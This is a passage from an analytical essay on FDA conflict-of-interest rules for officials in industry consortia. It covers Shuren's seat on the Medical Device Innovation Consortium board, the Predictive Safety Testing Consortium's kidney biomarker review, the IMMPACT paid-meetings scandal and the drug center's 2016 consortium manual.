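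A separate criminal statute forbids officials to take outside pay for government work. A board seat held on assignment is government work, so she can't accept a director's fee. The gift rules bar her from taking most presents from companies the FDA regulates, even those given at a board dinner. She may speak for the consortium before federal agencies only as far as her official duties properly include it. The rules on official fundraising also apply, and agencies often tell employees on boards to avoid fundraising.

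An agency's power to assign an official to a board must come from its own statutes, not from the exemption, as the Office of Government Ethics stated in a note to the regulation. Four days after the exemption took effect, the office issued *LA-13-05* (2013), a legal advisory for agencies planning such assignments.

A director also still has duties under state law. Unless the nonprofit releases her from them, an FDA employee on its board must act in its interest while owing loyalty to the government. The exemption removed the threat of prosecution, but the agency still has to manage her divided loyalties.

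Since 2013, an agency that keeps its staff off nonprofit boards has usually done so by choice. The FDA's drug center wrote its ban on fiduciary roles for liaisons in 2017, four years after Section 208, a criminal law, had stopped requiring one. The center may have had good reasons. The ethics office notes that some agencies rarely allowed board service even before 1996, for reasons of cost, policy or management.

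### The device center's director on a consortium board

Another part of the FDA made the opposite choice. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium, founded in 2012, works on methods for testing and evaluating products such as heart valves and insulin pumps. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, sat on its board. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Medical Device Innovation Consortium* list him as unpaid for each year from 2013 to 2017 and for 2023.

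The trade magazine MPO (2016) listed all 21 directors on the 2016 board. Twelve came from medical device and diagnostics companies, including Medtronic, Johnson & Johnson and Boston Scientific. Four of the twelve had regulatory affairs in their job titles, so dealing with agencies like Shuren's was part of their work. Shuren, who was in charge of approving devices, served with two other federal officials, one from the National Institutes of Health and one who directed the group that handles coverage decisions at Medicare.

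Shuren was a founding member of the board's executive committee. In 2012, an official whom the FDA assigned to such a seat would have needed a waiver or one of the other two ways to avoid the ban. From April 2013, the FDA's own approval was enough. Accounts differ on who started the consortium. 24x7, another trade magazine, reported that the trade association LifeScience Alley created it, while MDIC (2024), the consortium itself, credits Shuren as a co-founder. The consortium's account would be more awkward in a FACA lawsuit.

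The 2013 and 2014 filings also list Shuren as vice chair of the membership committee. If the committee recruited members, as such committees usually do, a device company might have found it hard to decline to join when the recruiters included the head of the center that would judge its next product.

The FDA also became a funder. It committed $30 million from the fees that device companies pay it to NEST, a consortium program that develops ways to judge devices from data on their everyday use, according to Medtech Insight's *A New NEST*. The consortium's revenue grew from $783,150 in 2013 to $28.2 million in 2024. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 404910* (2026) shows the consortium spent at least $3 million of FDA research money in 2025. A director from the FDA has an imputed interest in every such award, but since 2013 the exemption has allowed him to work on them unless the FDA tells him not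 to.

The consortium's own rules bar directors from voting on any matter in which they or their employer have a material or financial interest, according to its 2024 tax filing, reproduced in Siviq's *The Medical Device Innovation Consortium*. Under this rule, an FDA official on the board would have to abstain from voting on an FDA grant. The filing also states that representatives of for-profit members may fill up to 75 percent of the executive committee, which can run the consortium's business between board meetings.

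NEST balances industry and government more carefully. Its *Governing Committee Charter* (2025) sets up a committee of up to 14 people that approves the program's budget and goals. Device and laboratory trade associations fill four seats. Government agencies have another four and must fill at least three, one of them with an FDA representative. The agencies vote as a bloc with up to four votes, and the bloc can shrink if fewer trade representatives attend. Industry therefore can't outvote the government merely by sending more people, but the regulator can never outvote the trade associations either.

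The NEST committee mostly advises the program's president, and the consortium's board makes the final decisions. A seat on the committee is therefore probably not a directorship under Section 208, and FDA staff could probably have taken such seats even before 2013. The ethics office says officials should look at a position's powers and duties, whatever its title.

### The case against board seats

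The consortium's own chief executive provided the strongest evidence against the device center's approach. At a medical technology conference in 2024, Andrew Fish mentioned that Shuren sat on the board and said a small company could join for $5,000 a year and "rub shoulders with FDA". He also pointed out that the consortium's work was public and free to use, but he was still offering companies contact with their regulator as a benefit of paying dues. The drug center's rule against such pitches does not apply to the device center.

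In 2015 Public Citizen, the advocacy group that had sued over the lawyers' committee on judges, called on the FDA to leave the consortium. It also wanted the agency to withdraw its draft guidance on using patients' preferences as evidence in device reviews, a subject the consortium was also working on. According to FDAnews' *Group to FDA*, Public Citizen counted 23 members on the consortium's steering committee. Eleven represented the device industry or related businesses, and seven were FDA officials. Only one came from a patient group, which was partly funded by industry.

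It argued that the guidance would lower the standard for approval, because several examples in the guidance used patient preferences when the evidence on safety or effectiveness was inconclusive. It also pointed to a weight-loss implant that the FDA had approved although most members of an advisory committee had voted against its effectiveness. The FDA had relied on a study finding that patients would accept the risk.

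That study came from the FDA's own device center, so the implant shows how the agency used patient preferences but is little evidence of whether the consortium made it do so. Most of the other 17 comments on the draft praised the FDA's efforts, and AdvaMed, the device makers' main trade association, disagreed with part of it. Public Citizen's evidence shows a lopsided membership but falls well short of the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss ask for. The overlap with the industry's lobby later grew. Citeline's *After AdvaMed, Yared Takes Helm Of MDIC Board* reports that Nadim Yared, a device company's chief executive, became chair of the consortium a few months after finishing his term as chair of AdvaMed.

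The ethics office's reasons for trusting agencies are also weaker in a case like Shuren's. They apply well to a government chemist on the board of a chemical society. Her supervisor can order her to resign, and the society rarely needs anything from her agency. Shuren headed his center, so few people could supervise him. A consortium of device companies shares some of the FDA's aims, such as better tests, but its members would also like faster and cheaper approvals.

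### The case for board seats

A board seat gives an agency a vote, which a liaison doesn't have. If the company directors want to drop a study of why implants fail, an FDA director can vote against them and have the dissent recorded in the minutes, while a liaison can only argue. A director also sees the budget, and so learns which companies are paying for which projects. The three federal officials among the 21 directors on the 2016 board could not have won a vote alone, but they could have made an embarrassing decision harder.

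*Barrier Between Public Service and Nonprofits Falling*, a 2011 statement by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which advocates for federal employees, welcomed the exemption on broader grounds, arguing that working with outsiders often deters political manipulation of agency science. A scientist known throughout her field is harder to silence. This is a good argument for seats in professional societies, where her colleagues are other scientists. On a consortium's board, many of her colleagues work for companies that want something from her agency, so pressure may come from them as well as from politicians.

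Two months after the exemption took effect, the device center's associate director for science described in *COI and the Center for Devices and Radiological Health* (McMurry-Heath, 2013) how the center screened outside experts for conflicts of interest. Experts who answered general questions about a field declared their interests on a simple form, while those who discussed a specific product went through full vetting. The same principle supports letting officials join a board that deals only with precompetitive work, but it would also require them to step aside when the board's business involved a product under review or money from their own agency.

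On balance, the drug center's rule seems the better default for a consortium of regulated companies. The center's scientists can still hear and answer the technical arguments, which is most of what an agency needs from a consortium, without taking on a duty to keep the organization solvent. A board seat makes more sense when the agency is contributing large sums and wants a vote on how the consortium spends them. The agency should then publish the appointment and keep the official out of agency decisions about the consortium, neither of which the 2013 exemption requires.

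### Seats without votes

The FDA tried a compromise with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit through which hospitals, universities and technology companies develop common practices for AI in medicine. HIT Consultant (2024) reported in March that the coalition's first board included Troy Tazbaz, who ran the FDA's digital health center, and Micky Tripathi, the health department's coordinator for information technology. Both were nonvoting "federal liaisons." A board member told Fierce Healthcare that the two officials had the necessary government approvals.

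They were criticized even though they had given up the vote. On June 18 Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA to ask about its role in the coalition's plan for laboratories that would check medical AI. The lawmakers objected to Google and Microsoft's involvement and warned the agency against handing its responsibilities to a group that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. The board member replied that large technology companies had one of the board's seven votes.

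Both officials left the board within about three weeks. Tripathi said that his new job as the department's chief AI officer could create conflicts. The FDA said only that it no longer needed to be involved at that level. CHAI's *Predictive AI Newsletter* (2024) attributed both departures to a desire to avoid potential conflicts with the department's own work on AI. The timing suggests that the letter had some influence, though neither official said so. The FDA continued to give CHAI feedback, and staff from Tripathi's office stayed in CHAI's working groups.

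## FDA scientists as advisers in the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium

The FDA's device center put its director on one consortium's board, but the agency did not join the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which works on drugs. When that consortium launched in March 2006, the FDA promised only to advise it, according to Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006). But the agency also supplied some of the consortium's data, told the companies which analyses to add, and then ruled on the evidence.

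The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), an Arizona nonprofit funded by grants, gifts and company fees, convenes the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. The FDA and the University of Arizona created C-Path in 2005, according to the FDA's *MOU 225-15-017*.

### Members and advisers

Eight drug companies, including Merck, Novartis and Pfizer, joined the consortium at the start, along with SRI International, a nonprofit research organization that had helped found C-Path. Each company agreed to disclose how its laboratory tests for drug damage worked, and to try another company's test to see whether the results could be reproduced. C-Path would summarize the findings and submit them to the FDA, which planned to base guidelines on the methods it found reliable.

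*Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (Woosley, 2010), a set of slides by C-Path's president, includes a "formal legal agreement" in the consortium model. The slides list the FDA and the European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, as advisers, not members. As a nonmember, the FDA presumably did not sign the companies' agreement. It had its own memorandum with C-Path, which Woosley and Janet Woodcock, an FDA deputy commissioner, signed in 2005. The memorandum created no enforceable obligations and left each side to cover its own costs of attending meetings. Specific projects needed any separate formal agreement the law required.

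In *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, C-Path staff members Sauer, Walker and Porter (2015) write that regulators and companies need to discuss study design, data analysis, and how much evidence a new test needs. They argue that this relationship has to be more cooperative than a drug review. When a drug is approved, the company earns the profits while the regulator takes on a risk to public health, whereas everyone gains from a better safety test. But companies could also gain from a bad test that failed to detect the damage their drugs do.

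### The FDA's handbook for screening partners

The agency had already published advice on such arrangements in *The Leveraging Handbook* (2003), where "leveraging" meant sharing work or resources with outside organizations. Staff were to start with a public health problem, work out what the FDA could contribute, and then look for a partner. Before making an agreement, they should find out what stake the partner had in the issue and whether it had goals the FDA did not share.

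The handbook advised staff to avoid partnering with "prohibited sources" where possible. In the federal gift rules, this term means anyone the agency regulates or does business with, and anyone seeking a decision from it. The handbook said staff who chose such a partner anyway should show that the benefits clearly outweighed any appearance of undue influence. Drug companies are clearly prohibited sources, and C-Path, though a nonprofit, seems to be one too because it asks the FDA to accept its members' tests. Working with the companies through a nonprofit therefore reduces the conflict but does not remove it.

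An employee's own office could approve most projects. Proposals with less familiar legal or ethical problems went to the employee's center, and a few went on to a council of senior officials.

Some of the handbook's rules were legal requirements. Staff had to obey Section 208, the gift rules and FACA, and the FDA could delegate authority to a private body only if it supervised that body and kept the final decision. But the advice to choose partners fairly and avoid prohibited sources was "prudential", and managers could change it. So the handbook did not bar the FDA from working with a consortium of companies it regulated, if managers thought the project was worth the criticism.

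While Section 208 ruled out most board seats, the handbook also described the simpler role of federal liaison. An employee in this role presents the agency's views to an organization, reports back what others say, and owes a duty only to the government. The drug center wrote more detailed limits on liaisons in 2017.

### The kidney markers

Laboratories have traditionally detected kidney damage from drugs by measuring creatinine and urea nitrogen in the blood. Both measures miss early damage and show little about where in the kidney it is. Researchers at Merck and Novartis identified substances in urine that seemed to do better, tested them, and shared the findings with the other consortium members, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*.

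The consortium considered 22 kidney biomarkers and asked regulators to "qualify" seven of them, meaning accept them as evidence for a stated use. It submitted its first package on June 15, 2007.

The package contained 20 studies from Merck, 19 from Novartis and 4 from the FDA itself, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009). An FDA laboratory had measured one of the markers, a protein called KIM-1, in rats given four different kidney poisons, so the agency would be reviewing its own data.

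The ten members of the FDA's review team describe a demanding process in *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009). American, European and Japanese regulators met the consortium on July 12. By late November the consortium had sent eight more batches of material, much of it in answer to the team's questions.

One dispute concerned rats that had received a kidney poison but whose kidneys looked healthy under the microscope. If a marker rose in such a rat, the rise might reflect damage too early or too small to see, or it might be a false positive. The consortium preferred to leave these animals out of the analysis. The FDA team counted the rises as false positives because the consortium had too little data to show that visible damage followed.

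KIM-1 still did well on the stricter count. The reviewers used a scale on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In Novartis's rats, KIM-1 scored 0.89 and creatinine scored 0.72 at detecting damage to the kidney's tubules, the fine tubes that turn filtered fluid into urine.

The team also objected that the companies' pathologists knew each rat's dose when they graded its kidneys. A pathologist who expects damage may see more of it, which would make the markers look more accurate than they are. The team proposed that Merck and Novartis exchange slides. The consortium instead arranged for a pathologist at SRI International to regrade 256 of them.

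Blank and colleagues call this pathologist independent, although SRI was taking part in the consortium. The regrading was not fully blind either. Novartis had not recoded its slides, and Merck had only partly shuffled its own, so the pathologist might have guessed which animals had received high doses.

In 42 percent of cases, the SRI pathologist and Novartis disagreed about whether an animal was injured. In an analysis that left out the disputed healthy-looking rats, KIM-1's score on the Novartis slides fell from 0.95 to 0.82, still far above creatinine's 0.62. In the same stricter analysis, SRI's grades for the Merck slides did not establish that albumin, another of the seven markers, outperformed the older blood tests.

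Both agencies nevertheless accepted all seven markers in April 2008, for limited purposes. The FDA lets companies use them voluntarily in rat studies, alongside blood tests and microscopic examination of the kidneys. Neither agency endorsed them for routinely monitoring people in clinical trials, though companies could propose such uses case by case. Under these limits, a poor marker was more likely to waste money than to hide harm, because a company could not use a reassuring urine test to avoid examining the kidneys.

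Wider acceptance took another decade. In 2018 the FDA approved a panel of markers, including KIM-1, for use in early trials in healthy volunteers, according to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*.

### Where advice ended and review began

Sauer and colleagues describe an advice phase followed by a review phase, in which the agencies judge independently. Woosley's slides separate the two phases in the same way. In the kidney case, however, the reviewers kept advising after the consortium had submitted its data. The FDA was trying out a new procedure, which included a meeting to find gaps in the data before the full review. The team that judged the evidence also asked for extra statistics and laboratory checks, and randomly chose which tissue slides SRI's pathologist would see labeled as coming from untreated rats.

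This is a sensible way to get better evidence, but reviewers may become reluctant to reject a study that they have helped to repair.

Blank and colleagues do not say whether any of the ten FDA reviewers had advised the consortium's kidney group before June 2007. None of the ten helped to compile the submission, so the FDA kept compiling and reviewing separate. At least one member of the European team seems to have done both. Federico Goodsaid, one of the FDA reviewers, later wrote about C-Path's methods with the institute's president in Woosley, Myers and Goodsaid's *The Critical Path Institute's Approach to Precompetitive Sharing and Advancing Regulatory Science* (2010). The article shows how close the working relationship became, but it was published two years after the decision and is not evidence of bias in the review.

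C-Path also received informal feedback while the FDA was still reviewing the data. Woosley told Pink Sheet, in *Biomarker qualification*, that the agency's verbal feedback had been "quite positive". Such feedback did little harm in a voluntary pilot, but it would be valuable to a company awaiting a decision on its own drug.

The FDA team dated its written review January 2009, nine months after the decision. The consortium was still sending details of how its pathologists had graded the slides in June 2008. The agency had therefore accepted the markers before it had a full account of the grading, which worried its own reviewers. The European agency published its draft conclusions for comment in May 2008, which at least gave outsiders a chance to object before the final version.

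The FDA had its own reasons to want the project to succeed. It had announced the consortium at a press conference, contributed data, and used the application to test its new procedure. Section 208 deals with financial interests, so it does not cover an agency's wish for its own initiative to succeed.

The consortium also influenced the regulators' procedures. In 2014 the two agencies introduced letters of support, which encourage research on promising markers that are not yet ready to qualify. Sauer and colleagues trace these letters partly to the agencies' discussions with the consortium, which became the first applicant to receive one. The letters may well be useful, but a group of regulated companies helped design a form of official encouragement and then benefited from it.

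### The 2007 statute and its condition on industry money

Congress passed a law on such partnerships in September 2007, during the kidney review. Under *Critical Path Public-Private Partnerships* (21 U.S.C. 360bbb-5), the FDA can make collaborative agreements with universities, groups of universities and tax-exempt nonprofits. A partner needs experienced staff and the ability to develop better ways of testing medical products. It must also be able to work with companies, patients, insurers and others, and to raise money from governments, foundations and private individuals. A drug company cannot be the FDA's partner under this law, but it can join a consortium that the partner runs.

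By law, the FDA may make an agreement only if the partner promises to refuse project funding from any organization that makes or distributes products the FDA regulates. The partner may still accept such funding if it assures the FDA in the agreement that no source of funding will influence the project's results.

Read literally, the promise covers a project's results but not the choice of what to study, so companies could steer a consortium away from a kind of damage that their drugs often cause. A trade association neither makes nor distributes drugs, so the condition might not apply to its money. The wording also refers only to funding, but companies often contribute work instead. According to Sauer and colleagues, the consortium runs on an FDA grant, membership fees and members' in-kind contributions. In the kidney project, the most important contribution was the rat studies that Merck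 and Novartis had carried out.

The statute provides no way to check the promise, such as an audit, and sets no penalty for breaking it. The FDA must report to two congressional committees every year on what the partnerships have done, but it prepares the report with the partners, and the law does not require it to list the funders.

The kidney review suggests how the FDA could check for funders' influence itself. Funders rarely leave a record of their influence, so the agency would have to look for its effects on the research. It could require researchers to fix their methods of analysis in advance, which would stop them from later excluding animals whose results were inconvenient. It could also require the raw data. The consortium's first package lacked figures for individual rats, and the FDA team could run its own analysis, which differed from Merck's, only after it obtained them. A pathologist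 with no ties to the consortium could regrade slides without knowing the doses, and a laboratory that no member paid could repeat the main experiments. The FDA's own work on KIM-1 partly served as an independent repetition of this kind.

These checks would catch distorted results more easily than a distorted research agenda. The FDA would need a consortium's minutes and budgets, as well as its data, to learn why it dropped one marker and pursued another. A liaison who attends the meetings might notice pressure on the agenda, but someone who has spent years helping a project is not the best person to audit it.

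### Law, trust and convenience

Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, limited what the companies could discuss. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that dozens of lawyers had to define a "pre-competitive area" in which the companies could safely work together. The companies' agreement on patents looks more like a commercial bargain. Members could patent methods they developed together as long as they gave one another access, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006). The access requirement kept members from shutting each other out, but the patents could give a member a financial stake in which test the FDA accepted.

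C-Path served as the intermediary between the companies and the FDA mainly for reasons of trust. The 2006 announcement called the institute "neutral ground" and said companies' own safety tests were of limited value to the FDA because no independent party had validated them. The 2007 law requires the FDA's partner to be a university or a nonprofit, but C-Path was already a nonprofit when Congress passed it.

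It is less clear why the FDA stayed out of the membership. Section 208 and FACA both gave it good reasons in 2006, and the case under FACA was stronger because the FDA had helped to create the convener. But the announcement mentioned neither law, and the agency remained an adviser after the 2013 exemption for board seats. Sauer and colleagues describe the same role in 2015. *Immunoaffinity proteomics for kidney injury biomarkers in male beagle dogs*, a more recent study by Adedeji, McDuffie and colleagues from the kidney group, thanks FDA and European scientists "who served as advisors". The FDA probably kept the arrangement because it gave the agency's scientists a say in the research without making them answerable for the consortium.

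## The paid meetings on painkiller trials and the FDA's rules for consortia

Robert Dworkin, who taught at the University of Rochester's medical school, and Dennis Turk, a medical professor at the University of Washington, organized a series of private meetings on painkiller trials that began in 2002. They called their project the Initiative on Methods, Measurement, and Pain Assessment in Clinical Trials (IMMPACT). Drug companies paid to attend. FDA officials also attended, but the agency had no part in founding the meetings, unlike the nonprofit that ran the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which it had helped to create.

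The arrangement became a scandal in October 2013, after Craig Mayton, a lawyer in Ohio, used a public records request to get hundreds of the organizers' emails from the University of Washington.

### What the emails showed

Companies paid as much as $25,000 to attend a meeting, according to The Washington Post's *Big drug firms paid for access to FDA painkiller meetings, e-mails say* (2013). CBS News' *Reports* puts the top price at $35,000 for funding and attending meetings, while WORLD's *Pills and bills* puts it at $35,000 a year. The fee was at least $20,000 in 2003.

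A meeting usually brought 30 to 40 people to a hotel in the Washington area. They included academics, officials from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, and often as many as 14 company representatives. Only the companies paid. FDA officials who regulated painkillers also sat on the group's steering committee and wrote papers with company employees. PharmaTimes' *FDA under fire over industry-funded advisory meetings* (2013) reported that the European Medicines Agency also took part and that 11 drug companies, including Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, sponsored the group's website.

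Drug companies believed that standard trials missed the benefits of some painkillers, and the group's organizers wanted trial designs that would avoid these "false negatives." They published the group's conclusions as consensus statements in medical journals.

The emails were mostly about money. The blog PharmaGossip's *What price influence?* (2013), which reproduces the Post's article at greater length, quotes one that Dworkin sent to Turk in July 2003, after an Eli Lilly representative objected to the fee. Dworkin wrote that "20k is small change" and that companies were getting a great deal for it. His list of benefits began with "impact on FDA thinking" and also included learning what the FDA thought, meeting leading academics and becoming authors of journal articles.

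Another company's representative learned that ten companies had signed up at $25,000 each and asked whether a meeting in Washington really cost $250,000. Dworkin later told the Post that a meeting could cost as much as $150,000 and that he and Turk never knew in advance how many sponsors they would find. Fees from six companies would have covered that cost, so fees from ten would have left a surplus of $100,000.

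The two professors each received as much as $50,000 for a meeting. They said the money went into their university research accounts and paid for assistants, expenses and a small share of faculty time. In one email, Turk worried about how to "bury the post doc funds" if their accounts were too specific. The email suggests he did not want sponsors to see part of the budget, but it does not show that anyone misspent the money.

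The emails are good evidence of what the organizers thought they were selling, but much weaker evidence about the FDA. No official promises a company anything in the emails quoted in the press, and the FDA said its officials gained nothing financially from the meetings. Two of the officials later became consultants to the drug industry, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show they did anyone a favor while in office.

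### The warning from the NIH

An NIH official told the organizers early on that IMMPACT was open to criticism because a few big drug companies paid for it, and people would assume that those companies were "influencing the outcomes." The official suggested moving the meetings to the NIH campus and opening them to anyone interested, to avoid the stigma of a "pay to play process." WORLD reports that in 2003 an NIH official considered bringing a packed meal to the hotel to avoid eating an expensive dinner that the companies had paid for.

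Dworkin replied that it was "difficult to imagine how an open meeting would develop consensus recommendations." He had a point, since people find it easier to give up a position when no reporter is present. But the FDA's formal advisory committees routinely reach joint recommendations at meetings that FACA requires to be open.

IMMPACT has since become much more open. For the meeting behind *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* (Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Cherkin and colleagues, 2024), the group put the main presentations and full transcripts of the discussion online, and the participants still reached a consensus. This was not quite the open meeting that the NIH official wanted, because outsiders who read a transcript afterwards cannot join the discussion. But it shows that the group could have told the public much more in 2003 without giving up its method.

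### Did the meetings change how the FDA judges painkillers?

The most serious allegation concerns a trial design called enriched enrollment with randomized withdrawal. Everyone takes the drug first, usually for four to six weeks if it is an opioid. Researchers then randomly assign only the patients who tolerate the drug and find it helpful to stay on it or switch to a placebo. In an ordinary trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo at the start.

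Suppose 400 people with back pain start taking a new opioid, and 160 drop out because it makes them sick or doesn't help. The company then compares 120 people who stay on the drug with 120 who switch to a placebo. The comparison shows whether the drug keeps working in people who have already done well on it. This is useful to know because doctors normally stop a drug that doesn't help, but it doesn't show how the drug would work in the next 400 patients who start it.

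Opioids cause a further difficulty. Kolodny (2020), in *How FDA Failures Contributed to the Opioid Crisis*, points out that patients who take an opioid every day for weeks become physically dependent on it. Those switched to a placebo go into withdrawal, which makes them more sensitive to pain, so the drug looks better by comparison. They may also realize they are no longer getting the drug, which defeats the purpose of a placebo.

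Kolodny says that since approving oxymorphone in 2006, the FDA has relied on such trials as evidence that opioids work for chronic pain, and that it decided to do so because of discussions at the IMMPACT meetings. His source for the claim about the meetings is a 2013 news report. He is a physician and has served as an expert witness for states and counties suing opioid makers, so he has an interest in the dispute. That doesn't affect his criticism of the trial design, which anyone can check.

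Some evidence supports the link. The timing is consistent with it, as the meetings began four years before the oxymorphone approval. In 2007 Bob Rappaport, who ran the FDA division that reviewed painkillers, gave a presentation called "The Impact of IMMPACT," in which he acknowledged the group's influence on the agency's thinking. In December 2012 the FDA issued draft guidance on enriched enrollment, and one of its senior officials called the approach "potentially powerful."

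But an agency can learn from a meeting without being corrupted by it, and the FDA might have accepted the design on its merits even if companies had paid nothing. Carpenter and Moss would want proof that policy moved away from the public interest and that industry deliberately moved it. The emails come unusually close to proving intent, but they record only what the organizers thought the companies wanted. It is still unclear what FDA reviewers thought of the design before the meetings and, if they changed their minds, why. The agency's internal memos from 2002 to 2006 might settle that.

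### The FDA's defense

The FDA said it was "unaware of any improprieties." Its spokesman, Steven Immergut, told CBS News that recent discussions had concerned trial design, not any particular painkiller. This is a fair answer to the charge that companies bought approval for their drugs, but it doesn't address the more plausible worry that they helped set the standard for all painkillers.

Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug center, said that the agency's public-private partnerships must follow strict rules on transparency and funding. He argued that these rules did not apply to IMMPACT because the FDA had not initiated it and it was "set up as a private group."

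Throckmorton's argument resembles the one that wins cases under FACA. Two professors founded IMMPACT, chose the guests and handled the money. FDA officials sat on the steering committee, which gave the agency influence, but courts have held that influence does not amount to control. The argument would have been weaker if the officials had run the committee.

In the last two years before the scandal, the FDA could hardly describe IMMPACT as somebody else's private group. Immergut said that in 2011 IMMPACT had become part of ACTTION (Analgesic, Anesthetic, and Addiction Clinical Trial Translations, Innovations, Opportunities, and Networks), a public-private partnership in which the FDA works with the University of Rochester, companies, patient groups and others. The most embarrassing emails, though, were much older than the partnership.

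ACTTION has received research contracts and grants from the FDA as well as money from drug and device companies, according to a disclosure in *Ensuring transparency and minimization of methodologic bias in preclinical pain research*, by Andrews, Latrémolière and colleagues. For the meeting behind that paper, ACTTION covered travel, hotel and meals for authors who worked in neither industry nor government, which avoided the NIH official's difficulty over dinner. The paper also warns readers not to infer that the FDA endorses it.

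Dworkin still had extensive ties to industry. In *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, he disclosed FDA and NIH research funding over the previous five years, along with payments for advice from more than 60 companies. Such ties are common among specialists in clinical trials, and his were public. But the FDA was paying for his work on trial methods while many of the companies affected by it also paid him, and no rule about FDA employees would cover this.

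### The inquiry in Congress

Two days after the first articles appeared, Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia asked FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg for a full investigation. According to *In 'Pay-for-Access' Story, Could FDA Be Experiencing its First Scandal of 2013?* (Gaffney, 2013), he wanted details of every meeting at which anyone had paid the FDA or the organizers more than $1,000. He also wanted the names of FDA staff who had left to work for companies that had paid to attend the same meetings.

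The $1,000 threshold would have applied to ordinary trade conferences, since registration for the device industry's main conference that year cost up to $2,595. Gaffney asked several people who had arranged for FDA staff to attend meetings what the agency wanted to know beforehand. None could remember being asked for more than the registration form and the price.

Manchin said some companies had influenced an FDA decision "with a $25,000 contribution," referring to the agency's delay in tightening controls on products containing the opioid hydrocodone. The emails reported in the press did not show such influence.

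In February 2014 Manchin and Senator David Vitter of Louisiana wrote to the dean of Rochester's medical school to ask what the meetings had cost, which companies had attended and what each had paid (Gaffney, 2014, *FDA 'Pay-to-Play' Scandal Drags on as Senators Press Agency, Academics for Details*). Manchin said he still had no "complete response" from the FDA.

By then the dispute had shifted to Zohydro, a hydrocodone painkiller without the features that make some similar drugs harder to abuse. The FDA had approved it in October 2013 although an advisory committee had voted 11 to 2 against it, according to BioWorld. Citing the paid meetings, three House members asked the health department's inspector general to examine whether industry had improperly influenced the approval. Gaffney (2014), in *Legislators Call for Government Investigation Into Industry Influence on FDA Approval*, reports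 that Zogenix, the company selling Zohydro, denied attending the meetings. MedPage Today, a medical news site, reported that the drug's original manufacturer, Elan, had attended.

Elan's attendance is weak evidence that the approval was corrupt. The meetings dealt with methods, and the FDA decides against its advisory committees' recommendations about a quarter of the time. Hamburg defended the approval before a Senate committee that March.

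The House members asked for a reply by April 15, 2014. In June, Kivela wrote in *Critics of Zohydro ER Approval Suspect Conflict of Interest with Pharmaceutical Industry* (2014) that the investigations were only beginning. Neither the senators nor the inspector general appears to have published any findings, and the allegation that the payments improperly influenced the FDA remains unproven.

### How the drug center now approves consortium work

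In 2013, Citeline's trade article *FDA/Industry Interactions Might Get Revised Rules Of Road After Opioid Publicity* suggested that the affair might lead to new rules. The drug center published its manual on consortia on December 9, 2016 (Brennan, 2016, *FDA’s CDER Lays Out Rules for Public-Private Partnerships*). The manual took effect the following month. Its stated purpose is to make the center's growing work with consortia consistent, and it does not mention IMMPACT. The scandal may have encouraged the center to write the manual, but the timing alone does not show that.

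If the FDA pays a contractor to create a consortium, the manual covers the consortium but not the contract. ACTTION, with its FDA contracts, seems to fit this description.

Under the FDA manual, a scientist at the drug center who is invited to join a consortium must first tell her supervisor. If her office is interested, the convener submits a formal request. The head of her office and the center's director then consider how relevant the subject is, how much the work could help public health, what it would cost and whether it would create a real or apparent conflict of interest. They can consult the agency's lawyers and ethics staff. The director must approve the work before anyone spends staff time on it. The head of the office then chooses the liaison, because scientists may not appoint themselves.

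In the request form, the convener promises that any fees will be "directly related to the costs" of the consortium's work. It also promises not to suggest that money buys access or influence, or imply that the FDA endorses it or its products. It must publish the results, post regular updates on its website, and confirm that it understands the federal ethics rules that bind FDA staff.

Each liaison reports once a year on whether the work is still useful. A liaison who suspects that the convener has broken a promise must promptly tell the center's director and the head of her office. The center keeps a database of requests, including those it refuses, and a public list of the consortia it has approved.

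According to the manual's questions and answers, an employee may serve as a liaison if a federal statute "expressly authorizes such service with the organization." The center evidently doesn't apply this condition literally, since very few statutes name a particular consortium and a strict reading would rule out most of those on the center's own list. The condition resembles the one the Justice Department set for board seats in 1996, which the 2013 exemption made unnecessary even for directors.

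### What a liaison may say

The center treats advising a consortium and reviewing drugs as separate jobs, so a liaison must keep to general terms. She may say what reviewers are likely to consider important and comment on the strength of different types of evidence. But she may not say whether the evidence is good enough for a regulatory decision, or comment on documents the consortium plans to send to FDA reviewers.

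At a meeting on painkiller trials, for example, an FDA official could say that reviewers worry about patients guessing when they have been switched to a placebo, or that a twelve-week trial is usually more informative about chronic pain than a two-week one. She could not say that a particular company's twelve-week trial would be enough for approval.

The distinction is harder to maintain when everyone at the meeting is planning the same kind of trial. If a liaison says that reviewers are generally comfortable with enriched enrollment, every company there learns something valuable about its own application, even though she hasn't discussed any of them. The manual permits this because the information is general. Companies that couldn't afford to attend would have to wait for the information to be published.

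The ban on taking part in a consortium's financial decisions also covers advice, so a liaison may not offer official opinions on how the consortium should divide its fees, grants or contracts. Employees may not use their government positions to raise private funds. The consortium's partners may not appear to raise money on the FDA's behalf or ask for money on government property.

The rule on recusal is less strict. If a liaison has a significant role in reviewing an application "directly related" to the consortium's work, she must promptly tell her supervisor, and the center decides case by case whether she must recuse herself. She can still review applications unrelated to the consortium.

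### The older rule on standards groups

A separate FDA regulation, 21 CFR 10.95, was already in force when IMMPACT began. It applies when employees help outside groups set standards, which it defines to include "testing methodology" and "scientific protocols." IMMPACT's recommendations on how to run painkiller trials arguably qualify, though the group could reply that nobody had to follow them.

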